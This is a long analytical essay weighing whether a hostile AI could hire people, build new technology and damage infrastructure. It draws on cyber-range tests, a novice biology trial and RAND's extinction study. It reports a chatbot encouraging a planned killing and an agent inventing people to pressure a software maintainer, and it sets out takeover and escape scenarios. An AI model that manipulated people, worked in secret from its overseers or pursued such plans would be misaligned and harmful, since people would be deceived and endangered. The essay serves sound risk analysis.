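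Krook describes a more disturbing case, that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot in December 2021 that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. Police arrested him that month with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle (Krook says Buckingham Palace). According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. Chail was mentally ill and already had the plan. The case shows that a chatbot can strengthen a violent intention, and an AI that talked to millions of people could presumably find others with such intentions. But it could not rely on them to follow instructions or keep quiet.

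In live-internet runs by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent invented several people to press the same request on the maintainer of a piece of software, who refused. This went further than the email that the Hugging Face agents decided not to send, and it shows that an agent will try to manipulate people outside the test. But one refusal is little evidence of how often such pressure would work, particularly as the maintainers of widely used software have reason to be wary of strangers.

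Persistence can also put people off. When Rogers hesitated over a $110 job delivering flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours and then emailed him. He found this unpleasant. For an AI trying to stay unnoticed, an annoyed worker who writes about the experience is worse than one who ignores the advertisement.

### Human organisers who hire strangers

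People have already tried something like the hiring part of this scenario. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments have accused Russian intelligence services of paying strangers they find online to commit arson and other sabotage. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, counted 3 Russian attacks in Europe in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024 (*Russia's Shadow War Against the West*, 2025). His figures include attacks that did not use online recruits.

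One of the best-documented cases is a fire in March 2024 at a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held goods for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, a young British man with no training as a spy, organised it for the Wagner Group, Russian mercenaries he had contacted online, and recruited others to set it. The fire caused about £1 million of damage and killed nobody. Police arrested Earl within weeks, and in October 2025 a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. His contacts in the Wagner Group did not stand trial.

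People were giving the orders, so treating this as evidence about AI is an inference. But it does suggest that an organiser can get sabotage done without meeting the people who do it, and that some will do it knowing it is a crime. An AI could also organise sabotage remotely, and like the organisers abroad, it would not be there for the police to arrest.

The scale of the damage gives the scenario less support. An organisation with money, experienced staff and state protection backed the Leyton fire, which burned part of one industrial site. The organisers may have wanted to frighten and divert their opponents without provoking a war, so the limited damage may reflect their aims rather than their recruits' abilities. But no known operation of this kind has come close to causing mass casualties, so anyone who expects an AI to do so with similar workers needs to explain what it would do differently.

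### Reliability against secrecy

An AI would have some advantages over a human organiser. It could write to thousands of people at once in their own languages, remember every conversation and work without sleep. It wouldn't need to trust a deputy who might be arrested and questioned. If it could earn money online, wages would be a minor expense at RentAHuman's prices. Hiring a hundred workers at $25 each would cost $2,500, less than two weeks' rent for the single server in the earlier example.

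However, people hired at low wages are not necessarily reliable. Extending the earlier 20-person example shows what an AI would risk by hiring spare workers to make up for this. Suppose the plan consists of 20 jobs, and each worker has a 50 percent chance of doing a job properly. With one worker per job, the chance that all 20 get done is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. With five workers per job, the chance that at least one succeeds at a given job is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent, and the chance that all 20 jobs get done is about 53 percent.

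The plan now involves 100 people. If each has a 2 percent chance of reporting something odd, the chance that nobody does is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 percent, compared with 67 percent for 20 people. Replacing workers only after they fail would need fewer people but take longer.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation again assumes that the workers are independent. One report also might not ruin a plan, because the police may ignore it or the worker may know too little to help them. Under this calculation, an AI has better odds if its plan needs only a few simple errands. The odds are worst in scenarios where people build or guard things for an AI over months or years, because those workers learn more and are harder to replace.

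Payments create another risk. RentAHuman first paid users in cryptocurrency, but by July it was using ordinary card and bank networks, according to JURIST. JURIST's writer could register from Iran but was told that the site's jobs were not available in his country. He objects to this as a crude filter based on nationality, and it may well be unfair, but it also shows that payment rules can keep people off such a site before they have done anything suspicious. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*, relaying a report in Wired, adds that the company settles disputes by hand and charges for verification to reduce fraud.

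Because of these checks, an AI hiring workers would have to deal with other people and leave records. It could use less careful sites or pay in other ways, but workers usually need to convert their earnings into money they can spend, and many would be suspicious of an employer who avoided normal payment. Investigators who found one worker after an attack would have messages, a payment and perhaps an account to trace. Whether they could connect these in time to prevent anything depends on how many stages the plan has and how long each one takes.

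## Can intelligence replace experiments and skilled hands?

An AI that has hired people still has to give them instructions that work. If its plan depends on new technology, the plan has to succeed in a world the AI knows imperfectly, and learning more about that world takes trials, equipment and time. People who make this trial-and-error objection can accept that a machine might become far more intelligent than any human, but they argue that intelligence doesn't make a chemical reaction finish sooner or a missing part arrive today.

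Suppose, as an invented example, that a project needs 100 rounds of experiments, and each round takes two weeks of thinking and two weeks of laboratory work. People would finish in 400 weeks, or nearly eight years. An AI that could do all the thinking instantly would still need 200 weeks, just under four years. To finish within a year, it would have to manage with 26 rounds or greatly speed up the laboratory work. The dispute is largely about how far an AI could reduce the number of rounds and the laboratory time each one takes.

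### Thirty years to build something new

In 2022 Yudkowsky retold his story of the mail-order laboratory. The tiny machines it produces were now "diamondoid bacteria", self-replicating devices that spread around the world and kill everyone at once. Nikita Sokolsky's *Contra EY* (2022) replies to that version. Sokolsky thought there had been surprisingly little resistance to its assumption that the AI designs everything from existing human data and then builds it without the failures that human inventors go through.

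Sokolsky looked at how long people have taken to develop new technologies. Moderna had a first batch of its Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, but the method behind it was already 36 years old. Technologies with little earlier work to draw on took much longer. Submarines took 63 years from a working prototype to sinking a warship, and LEDs took at least 30 to become useful for lighting. Sokolsky accepted that an AI would think better than people, never sleep and waste no time on coordination. But it would depend on human hands until it had built something to replace them, so he predicted at least 30 years of work.

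The historical comparison depends on when one starts counting, which weakens it. Sokolsky counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but physicists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, less than seven years before Hiroshima. A commenter on *Contra EY* argued that some inventions took a long time because nobody was pushing hard or because the right materials didn't exist yet. Thirty years is therefore not a reliable minimum. Still, a very large workforce spent several years building and testing the bomb, far longer than Yudkowsky's single week.

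Another forum user, whom Sokolsky quotes at length, argued that hacking a factory would not give an AI a shortcut. Even highly automated factories make a particular set of products, need physical changes before they can make others, and rely on people to bring in materials and finish the assembly. A batch of chips takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to pass through a specialised plant. An AI could design a faster plant, but somebody would have to build it before it could make any chips.

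### What became of the molecular factory

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal looked for the research behind Yudkowsky's phrase "diamondoid bacteria". titotal found no scientific literature on it, but did find a group of scientists who had tried to work out how to build things from diamond a few atoms at a time.

The idea of a nanofactory goes back to Eric Drexler, who proposed shrinking the methods of a factory to the scale of molecules. In the early 2000s two theorists, Freitas and Merkle, became the main figures in the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project to build one. The project's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine that might fit on a desktop and would make large products with atomic precision. It was also supposed to be able to build other nanofactories, so their number would grow quickly. According to titotal, the group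 expected to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

As far as titotal could tell, everything on the group's publication list was theory or computer simulation. One paper simulated a tool that carries a pair of atoms to a surface, attaches them and withdraws. This is harder than it sounds because a tool this small can't grip anything. titotal compares it to laying a brick by gluing your hand to it, gluing the brick to the foundation and then ripping your hand away. The outcome depends on which bond breaks. In the simulation, the better of two tools left the atoms behind in only one attempt out of five. A later paper reported that the same tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation, which titotal found hard to believe.

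Only one team in the project did experiments. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, began as a critic. He told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. Without good images, they couldn't have told whether they had put an atom in the right place. They switched to an easier material and operated a tiny mechanical switch, but they didn't assemble anything. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s.

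titotal guessed that at the current rate of research such factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Moriarty also thought Yudkowsky's scenario was a very long way off. Scientists had been moving single atoms around on surfaces for 33 years, and nobody had yet used the technique to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Enthusiasts have a poor record of forecasting here. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010.

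This is good evidence against one design but weaker evidence against tiny machines in general, because a single underfunded project explored only a small part of what might be possible. titotal was more impressed by work on structures made from DNA, including one that researchers had used to target tumours in mice. *grey goo is unlikely* makes a broader case against self-replicating machines that outperform living cells. For example, a very small device cannot keep one part much hotter than another, and a machine made largely of a rare material would struggle to find enough of it to replicate. An AI could not overcome such limits by being clever, though it could look for designs that avoid them.

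### How much simulation can do

Yudkowsky answers these doubts by pointing to AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could do that without an enormous computer, and then a specialised program did it in 2020. This supports the idea that computation can replace laboratory work, but AlphaFold learned from many protein structures that people had determined by experiment. Sokolsky added that it predicted only one stable shape for each protein, although proteins move, and left out many of the molecules that proteins interact with. Later versions have removed some of these limitations.

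An AI that tried to calculate everything else would have to trade accuracy against time. A simulation of a physical process advances in small steps, and smaller steps make it more accurate but slower. Molecules are particularly difficult to simulate because the computation needed for an exact quantum result generally grows exponentially with the number of particles. Chemists therefore use approximations, and titotal says that good ones can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer.

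However, an AI wouldn't have to simulate everything. Some commenters on *Contra EY* pointed out that the theoretical limits apply to the hardest cases, and that an AI could choose designs whose behaviour is easy to predict. It could also learn from published experiments. One commenter suggested that if a bond's strength varies by 5 percent either way, the designer can apply 10 percent more energy than needed, much as engineers make a bridge stronger than necessary. But this works only where too much force does no harm. It would not have helped the Nanofactory Collaboration's tool, because pulling harder could take the atoms away as well.

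An AI could also prepare alternatives in case a prediction turned out wrong. Suppose a device has 50 parts, each with a 94 percent chance of working as predicted. The chance that they all work is

0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent.

If every part has one independent alternative, the chance that a part and its alternative both fail is 0.06², or 0.36 percent, and the chance that the whole device works rises above 80 percent. But the alternatives may not be independent. If the simulation gets some piece of chemistry wrong, every design that relies on that chemistry may fail together, and the AI would find out only by trying one.

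Simulation and existing data help most when the AI works on problems close to what people have already measured. They might save years on a long project, which would make the slower scenarios more plausible. Yudkowsky's one-week scenario requires them to replace nearly all the experiments, and neither side has shown that they would.

Simulation is less useful for predicting people. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay that argues for taking AI risk seriously, accepts that an AI might find astonishing ways to break into software, because it can test its ideas on code. But the essay is very sceptical that an AI could predict a society well enough to start a civil war through a series of odd little actions. A plan that depends on dozens of hired strangers also involves a lot of uncertainty about how people will behave.

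### Who would run the experiments?

An AI might accept that it needs experiments and persuade people to do them. In his own forecast, Sokolsky imagined an AI that spends decades convincing people to run complex experiments, supposedly to raise living standards, until it no longer needs their help. His objection is therefore more about speed than the final outcome.

Running experiments in parallel could make the process faster. If all 100 rounds in the earlier example were independent, ten laboratories could do the 200 weeks of practical work in 20 weeks. But researchers often need the result of one experiment to decide what the next should be, and if every round depended on the one before, the extra laboratories would save no time.

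Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in a comment on titotal's post that the past progress of human science was the wrong comparison, and asked what a million superintelligences could achieve in a few years. He put the chance of some very powerful technology resembling a nanofactory at about 50 percent, but the chance that it would be diamondoid at only about 5 percent. titotal replied that experiments would probably be the bottleneck for an AI working in secret. If the AI employed people in a laboratory, the work would proceed at human speed. Without them, it would need a specialised automated laboratory, and people would have to build that first, which would probably take more than a few years.

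Kokotajlo answered that he hadn't assumed secrecy. He thought that AIs with an obedient nation of human servants might build an automated laboratory in less than a year, and would need a few years at most. titotal doubted that everyone in such a nation would keep quiet and that a million superintelligences would cooperate. Both acknowledged that their probabilities were guesses. Their disagreement depends heavily on whether the AI has to hide.

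An AI with a country's resources behind it could run hundreds of experiments at once and might finish in years what would take people decades. The objection is therefore less damaging to *AI 2027*, in which governments let AI systems run factories and research, and to the version of Karnofsky's scenario in which AIs have a well-defended headquarters. An escaped AI on a few rented servers would find it much harder to run so many experiments, because it would have to pay for every laboratory, give each one a believable reason for the work, and hope that nobody shared what they knew with the others.

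### Using what already exists

The AI could also do without new technology. Sokolsky considered an AI that wants to kill everyone and doesn't care whether it survives. He thought that some of its options would need decades of development and that people could already carry out the others without AI, so an AI would add only somewhat to an existing danger. A commenter objected to "somewhat", saying they would be a good deal more worried if a national government firmly decided to wipe out humanity by existing means, and that an AI might be better at hiding its intentions. The objection seems right, because part of the reason nobody has used existing means in this way is that hardly anyone capable of it has wanted to.

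Nintil makes the most deliberate case that an AI could be dangerous without exotic inventions. The essay assumes that the AI has a hostile goal, but that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, no scientific discovery will radically empower the AI, and it can't manipulate people any better than the most skilled con artist. The AI's remaining advantages are fast thinking, perfect memory and good planning. The essay compares it to a version of Google whose employees can share thoughts and think 100 times faster, and argues that such an organisation could threaten humanity if it had enough time.

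This reply answers the objection to the sabotage scenario, which never needed a new invention. It also answers part of the objection to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, although the robot economy it describes would need a lot of new engineering. But the reply also implies that the AI can do only as much harm as existing means allow. Some trial and error remains too, because a technique that specialists have used for decades may be entirely new to the person the AI has hired.

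### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Such a person lacks tacit knowledge, and may know that a sample should look healthy but be unable to recognise a healthy one. An AI could fill some of the gap by answering questions and looking at photographs. The best test so far of whether this works is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which put 153 people with very little laboratory experience into a real biology laboratory for eight weeks.

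The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. Everyone worked on five tasks that together resembled the laboratory work of making a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

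The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed a task caring for living cells | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Same task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The two groups differed by only one person in how many completed the core sequence. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. They calculated that, at the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

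They therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. The model estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the help could be moderately harmful, have no effect or be very beneficial. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Even at the top of that interval, the internet group's 6.6 percent success rate would rise to only about 15 percent, and roughly five novices in six would still fail.

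AI help looked more useful when measured by partial progress. The group with AI did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at the cell task about six days earlier. People who get further in eight weeks might finish if they had longer. Still, participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how a skilled person moves and what a good result looks like, which are hard to describe in text.

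The trial also raises doubts about a simple version of the tacit-knowledge argument. The researchers had expected the cell task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for that task, but they were often wrong when participants needed exact technical choices. Some of what held the novices back was ordinary knowledge that the models of the time didn't have.

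### Hired hands, newer models and trained staff

The participants reasonably represent the unskilled people an AI might hire for technical work, but the trial made their work easier in several ways. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, and they attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. Hong and colleagues did not require them to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and separated the tasks so that nobody had to complete one continuous project. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. Someone who takes a $25 job without knowing its purpose would probably do worse.

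The AI could hire many people and need only one of them to succeed, and five participants did complete the core sequence using only the internet. But each extra worker would need weeks in a suitable laboratory, which is much harder to arrange than a quick errand, and a laboratory full of beginners would presumably attract questions.

In one respect, the trial may understate what an AI could do with such workers. Participants decided what to ask and when, and had to judge the answers without much background knowledge. Two in five never uploaded an image for a model to examine. In the sabotage scenario, the AI would be in charge, so it could demand a photograph after every step and notice mistakes the worker had missed. Hong and colleagues didn't test that arrangement. But they found that participants who used the models more did no better at the cell task, so closer contact with an AI might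 not have helped.

The trial's other limitation is that most of its models came out before July 2025, and the researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case for more advanced systems. Better models could reduce the technical mistakes, and more practice could make novices better at using them. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which appeared in the same month as the trial, describes tests in which 57 novices answered questions, wrote code and directed software at a computer. Such tests can show whether AI improves a beginner's knowledge, but not whether the beginner can then do the work by hand.

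The trial is even weaker evidence about trained staff. An experienced worker already has much of the tacit knowledge, can spot a bad answer and knows what to ask next. Hong and colleagues cite other work in which AI systems have sped up trained researchers. An AI could therefore avoid much of the problem by hiring people with the right skills, or by paying a commercial laboratory to do the difficult parts, as in Yudkowsky's original story. But skilled workers are harder to deceive, because someone who can correct the instructions may also recognise what they are for.

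## How much physical damage could it do?

An AI with hardware, money, hired workers and sound instructions could still do very little damage. The damage would depend on its targets and how quickly people could repair them. The evidence includes past attacks on machinery, tests of current models and a study of human extinction, which concern harms of very different sizes.

The smallest scale of damage is local sabotage, such as a warehouse fire or a few days without running water in one town. Repair crews can cope with it, usually with help from elsewhere. In a national emergency, services that millions of people depend on fail together and stay off long enough for hundreds or thousands to die, but the country recovers. The largest scale is human extinction, which leaves nobody to recover. The gap between a national emergency and extinction is enormous, and includes the collapse of civilisation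 and the deaths of billions.

People often use evidence about one size of harm to argue about another. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) compares recent incidents of agents acting on their own with the rogue AI that some people fear could lead to doomsday, although it also reports that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Break-ins like the one at Hugging Face are much less serious than even local sabotage. Conversely, evidence that killing every human would be very hard doesn't show that an AI couldn't black out a country. In 2025, the year of its extinction study, RAND also published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, which warns of widespread disruption to essential services.

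### What malware has broken

Malicious software has damaged or stopped machinery several times. Three of the best-documented cases are the Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and two attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid.

| Attack | Physical effect | Recovery | Effort behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | Iran replaced them within months | Years of work, which most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel |
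| Ukraine, December 2015 | Cut power to about 225,000 customers | About six hours at most; control centres took months to recover fully | Russian military hackers, who had been in the networks for at least six months |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity supply | About an hour | The same hackers, with malware written for power grids |

Stuxnet is the strongest evidence that software alone can destroy equipment, but its makers probably had human help. In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer, who supplied information about the Natanz plant and helped to get the malware inside. Stuxnet spread to roughly 100,000 computers, but as far as anyone knows it damaged machinery only at Natanz, because its makers had written it for that plant's equipment. Spreading software widely is therefore much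 easier than causing widespread physical damage.

The Ukrainian blackouts were short because engineers could go to the substations and switch the power back on by hand. The attackers had turned equipment off without destroying much of it.

Restraint by these governments explains part of why the damage was limited. Stuxnet's makers wanted to stay hidden, and Russia may have meant the blackouts as a warning. But a later analysis by the security firm Dragos concluded that the 2016 attackers had also tried to set up lasting damage to equipment and had failed. When Russia set out to wreck Ukraine's power system from October 2022, it relied mainly on missiles and drones, which did far more lasting harm than its hackers had.

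Such attacks have become more common. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that in the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and disabled a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI. They affected more places than the Ukrainian blackouts, but each was local sabotage.

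Recovery can take much longer than the outage itself. SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) reports a survey of more than 330 industrial security workers. More than a fifth of their organisations had had a cyber incident in the past year. Of those incidents, 40 percent disrupted operations, and 19 percent took more than a month to fix fully. The affected sites weren't necessarily idle all that time, because a plant can often run again before engineers have finished cleaning its computers. But the long recoveries suggest that repair teams would be stretched if many sites needed them at once.

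### Tests on simulated networks

An AI might do what these state teams did with much less effort. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build with weaknesses for a model to find and exploit. In one range, "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company's office network. AISI estimates this would take a person about 20 hours.

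In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

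With only ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 could be partly luck. But the results don't depend on one company's claims about its own product. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests, which is a reason to doubt that Mythos was unique but also means that two companies had models with these abilities.

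The Last Ones contains no machinery, so it has little direct bearing on physical damage. AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. AISI warned against concluding much from this, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result didn't show what it could do with the industrial part. In May the newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

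A range is easier to attack than a defended plant in several ways. The models began with access to the network, which a real attacker has to gain first. AISI notes that its ranges have few defensive tools and no defenders looking for intruders, and that a model loses nothing by setting off an alarm. A real plant may also have mechanical safety devices and staff who can run equipment by hand, as the Ukrainian engineers did. However, many real plants have weaknesses, such as old equipment that is hard to update.

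AISI has since tested models on a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates a commercial research company's network. Its builders gave it strong security controls and did not plant a way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may refer to a single run. AISI spent five months building the range, and a model solved it the first time it was used.

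The result shows that models can attack networks that aren't full of planted holes. But OpenAI's safeguards were off, and nobody was defending the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security agency, said the results did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI expects the models to be more capable than it measured, since a larger budget or better supporting software would probably help them.

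### Moving a robotic arm

Zero Energy, like The Last Ones, has no industrial machinery. The American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI models on real equipment in a Virginia laboratory and published its preliminary findings on 6 October 2026. The laboratory represented a factory and contained hundreds of devices, including industrial controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the firm used two leading models that it declined to name.

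The models achieved all eight goals Booz Allen had set. In one run, they were acting inside the network's industrial part just over 16 minutes after breaking in. In another, they took control of the robotic arm and moved it. They had no engineering documents for the plant, and when an approach failed, they often found another.

One of Stuxnet's limits was its need for a team of specialists. If a model can work out how to control an unfamiliar plant in minutes, an attacker no longer needs such a team for every target. Help Net Security points out that the models mostly used ordinary methods a skilled engineer would also know, such as trying default passwords, so they contributed speed more than new ideas.

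The test was also easier for the models than a real attack would be. A person had to check and approve each step before they exploited a weakness or did anything physical, and no plant staff were trying to keep the equipment running. Some defences slowed the models, and a setting on one motor stopped them from starting it remotely. Moving an arm is much easier than causing damage that takes months to repair. Booz Allen also sells cyber security services, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, though they could still be right.

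Planning an attack is easier still. A study by Frenos, another security company, found that three leading commercial models produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems in about 90 percent of attempts. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the models worked from information Frenos gave them, and sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have. The best open-weight model succeeded in 36.2 percent of attempts. This gap matters if an escaped AI relies on an open-weight model, although such models have tended to catch up with commercial ones within months.

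Outside the laboratory, AI has had less success. Dragos reported in May 2026 that somebody had used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, in an intrusion against several Mexican government organisations and had identified a possible route into a water utility's controls. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached those controls. This is only one case, and a person supplied the hostile goal.

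### From one plant to a country

To cause a national emergency, an AI would have to do more than repeat a local attack. On 28 April 2025 a technical failure cut power to nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal, affecting tens of millions of people. Most of the equipment still worked, so grid operators could restart it, and they had restored almost all of the power by the next morning. A longer outage in dangerous weather can do more harm. In Texas in February 2021, millions of people lost electricity during a severe cold spell, many of them for days, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm.

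An attacker therefore gains little from a large blackout that lasts a few hours. To kill thousands of people, it would have to keep essential services off for days or weeks, either by damaging equipment that is slow to replace or by attacking again as fast as people made repairs. The attackers in 2015 and 2016 did not manage to do either.

An AI might have an advantage here because it can run many copies of itself. At $168 a run, 1,000 runs like those on Zero Energy would cost $168,000, much less than a government would spend on a team of specialists for several years. If the copies attacked hundreds of sites at once, utilities could not lend one another repair crews as they do after a storm. An AI could also hire saboteurs, and a small fire set during the attack might do more harm than it would alone.

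Attacks on hundreds of sites would not necessarily cause a national emergency. Suppose an AI attacks 200 utilities and disrupts 40 percent of them for four days each. This would cause 80 serious local emergencies. Whether they became a national one would depend on how close together they were, whether the sites relied on one another, and whether repair crews could still reach them. The example is only illustrative, because the percentage comes from the SANS survey and the four days from the British gas-turbine plant, and neither involved a coordinated campaign. The water attacks in seven American states did not cause a national emergency.

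Criminals have already shown that an attacker can disrupt a country without controlling any machinery. In May 2021, an attack on Colonial Pipeline's business computers led the company to shut down, as a precaution, a pipeline that carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The shutdown lasted about five days, and many petrol stations ran out of fuel. Few people, if any, were physically harmed. Since a criminal group could cause a disruption of this size, it seems quite plausible on present evidence that an AI could too. The evidence that an AI could cause mass deaths this way is much weaker.

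### RAND's attempt to describe extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers a far larger harm, human extinction. Vermeer, working with an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might use nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the climate to kill everyone.

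Nuclear weapons ranked as the least likely of the three to cause extinction. According to Scientific American, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone because people are too spread out. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland.

The team took engineered diseases more seriously. They thought a pandemic with nearly complete lethality might be possible, but that isolated communities would protect themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill them by other means. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*).

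Deliberate heating came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places, but a few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases might not. People make more plastic than that each year, so industry on the necessary scale already exists. An AI would have to run a large part of that industry without anyone noticing what it was for. The study calls this "a true extinction threat" but says it is unclear how AI would help to bring it about.

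RAND's four requirements, described earlier, apply to all three threats, and the team thought an AI lacking any one of them would fail. The team also thought that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and that even an attacker who wanted extinction would face "significant constraints".

The Existential Risk Observatory objected that a superintelligence would not have to limit itself to the three threats RAND chose. This is true, so the study cannot show that extinction is impossible. But a commenter on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replied that even a very capable AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should offer a counterexample. Unless they name another method, nobody can estimate how difficult it would be.

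### Does it have to kill everyone directly?

The Observatory's main argument is that an AI could take control long before it had killed everyone. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. By the Observatory's figures, the bombing killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction later by any means it chose.

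The example shows that conquerors don't need to kill most of a population, but Germany also had an army in the Netherlands and could occupy the country once it surrendered. An AI that relies on scattered computers and hired strangers has no comparable force. It could threaten further attacks, but it would still need a way to make people obey, and people who knew where its computers were might prefer to destroy them instead of obeying.

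Another reply is that an attacker could cause most of the deaths indirectly, through hunger, cold and disease. Modern cities need electricity, clean water and regular food deliveries. If these systems failed everywhere for a long time, far more people could die than in the attack itself. RAND researchers accept a version of this argument. They write that a much smaller population might face a high risk of extinction simply because it would be less able to survive the next catastrophe.

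This makes a global catastrophe easier to imagine, but it falls short of extinction. The world fed about a billion people in 1800, with no electricity and almost no machinery on farms. If a collapse reduced the population from more than 8 billion to that number, about seven people in eight would die. A few thousand people might be enough to revive the species, and there would still be hundreds of thousands of times that many. Fewer might survive, because most people no longer know how to farm without machines. But even if 99 percent of that billion died, 10 million people would be left.

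RAND suggests that another catastrophe could then kill the remaining survivors. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that some past natural events might have wiped out humanity if they had happened today. But such events are very rare, so the survivors would have time to rebuild unless something kept attacking them. RAND also expected a pandemic this severe to shut down the infrastructure that AI depends on, so the AI might be unable to continue the attack.

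## Could the machines manage without people afterwards?

An AI that brought down the human economy would also lose its own electricity and spare parts. The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in *Why I'm not worried about AI taking over the world*, a 2023 article in his newsletter Understanding AI, that such an AI would destroy itself, however clever it was. Computers depend on power lines, network cables, deliveries and repairs, and people do nearly all the work of providing them. Lee wrote that few if any robots were agile enough to fix overhead lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

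A blog post from the research group AI Impacts makes the same argument against Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing to a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead within the same second. The post replies that both sides can lose a conflict, because if everybody died tomorrow, nobody would be left to keep the AI's computers running and the attack would destroy the AI too.

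### One broken part

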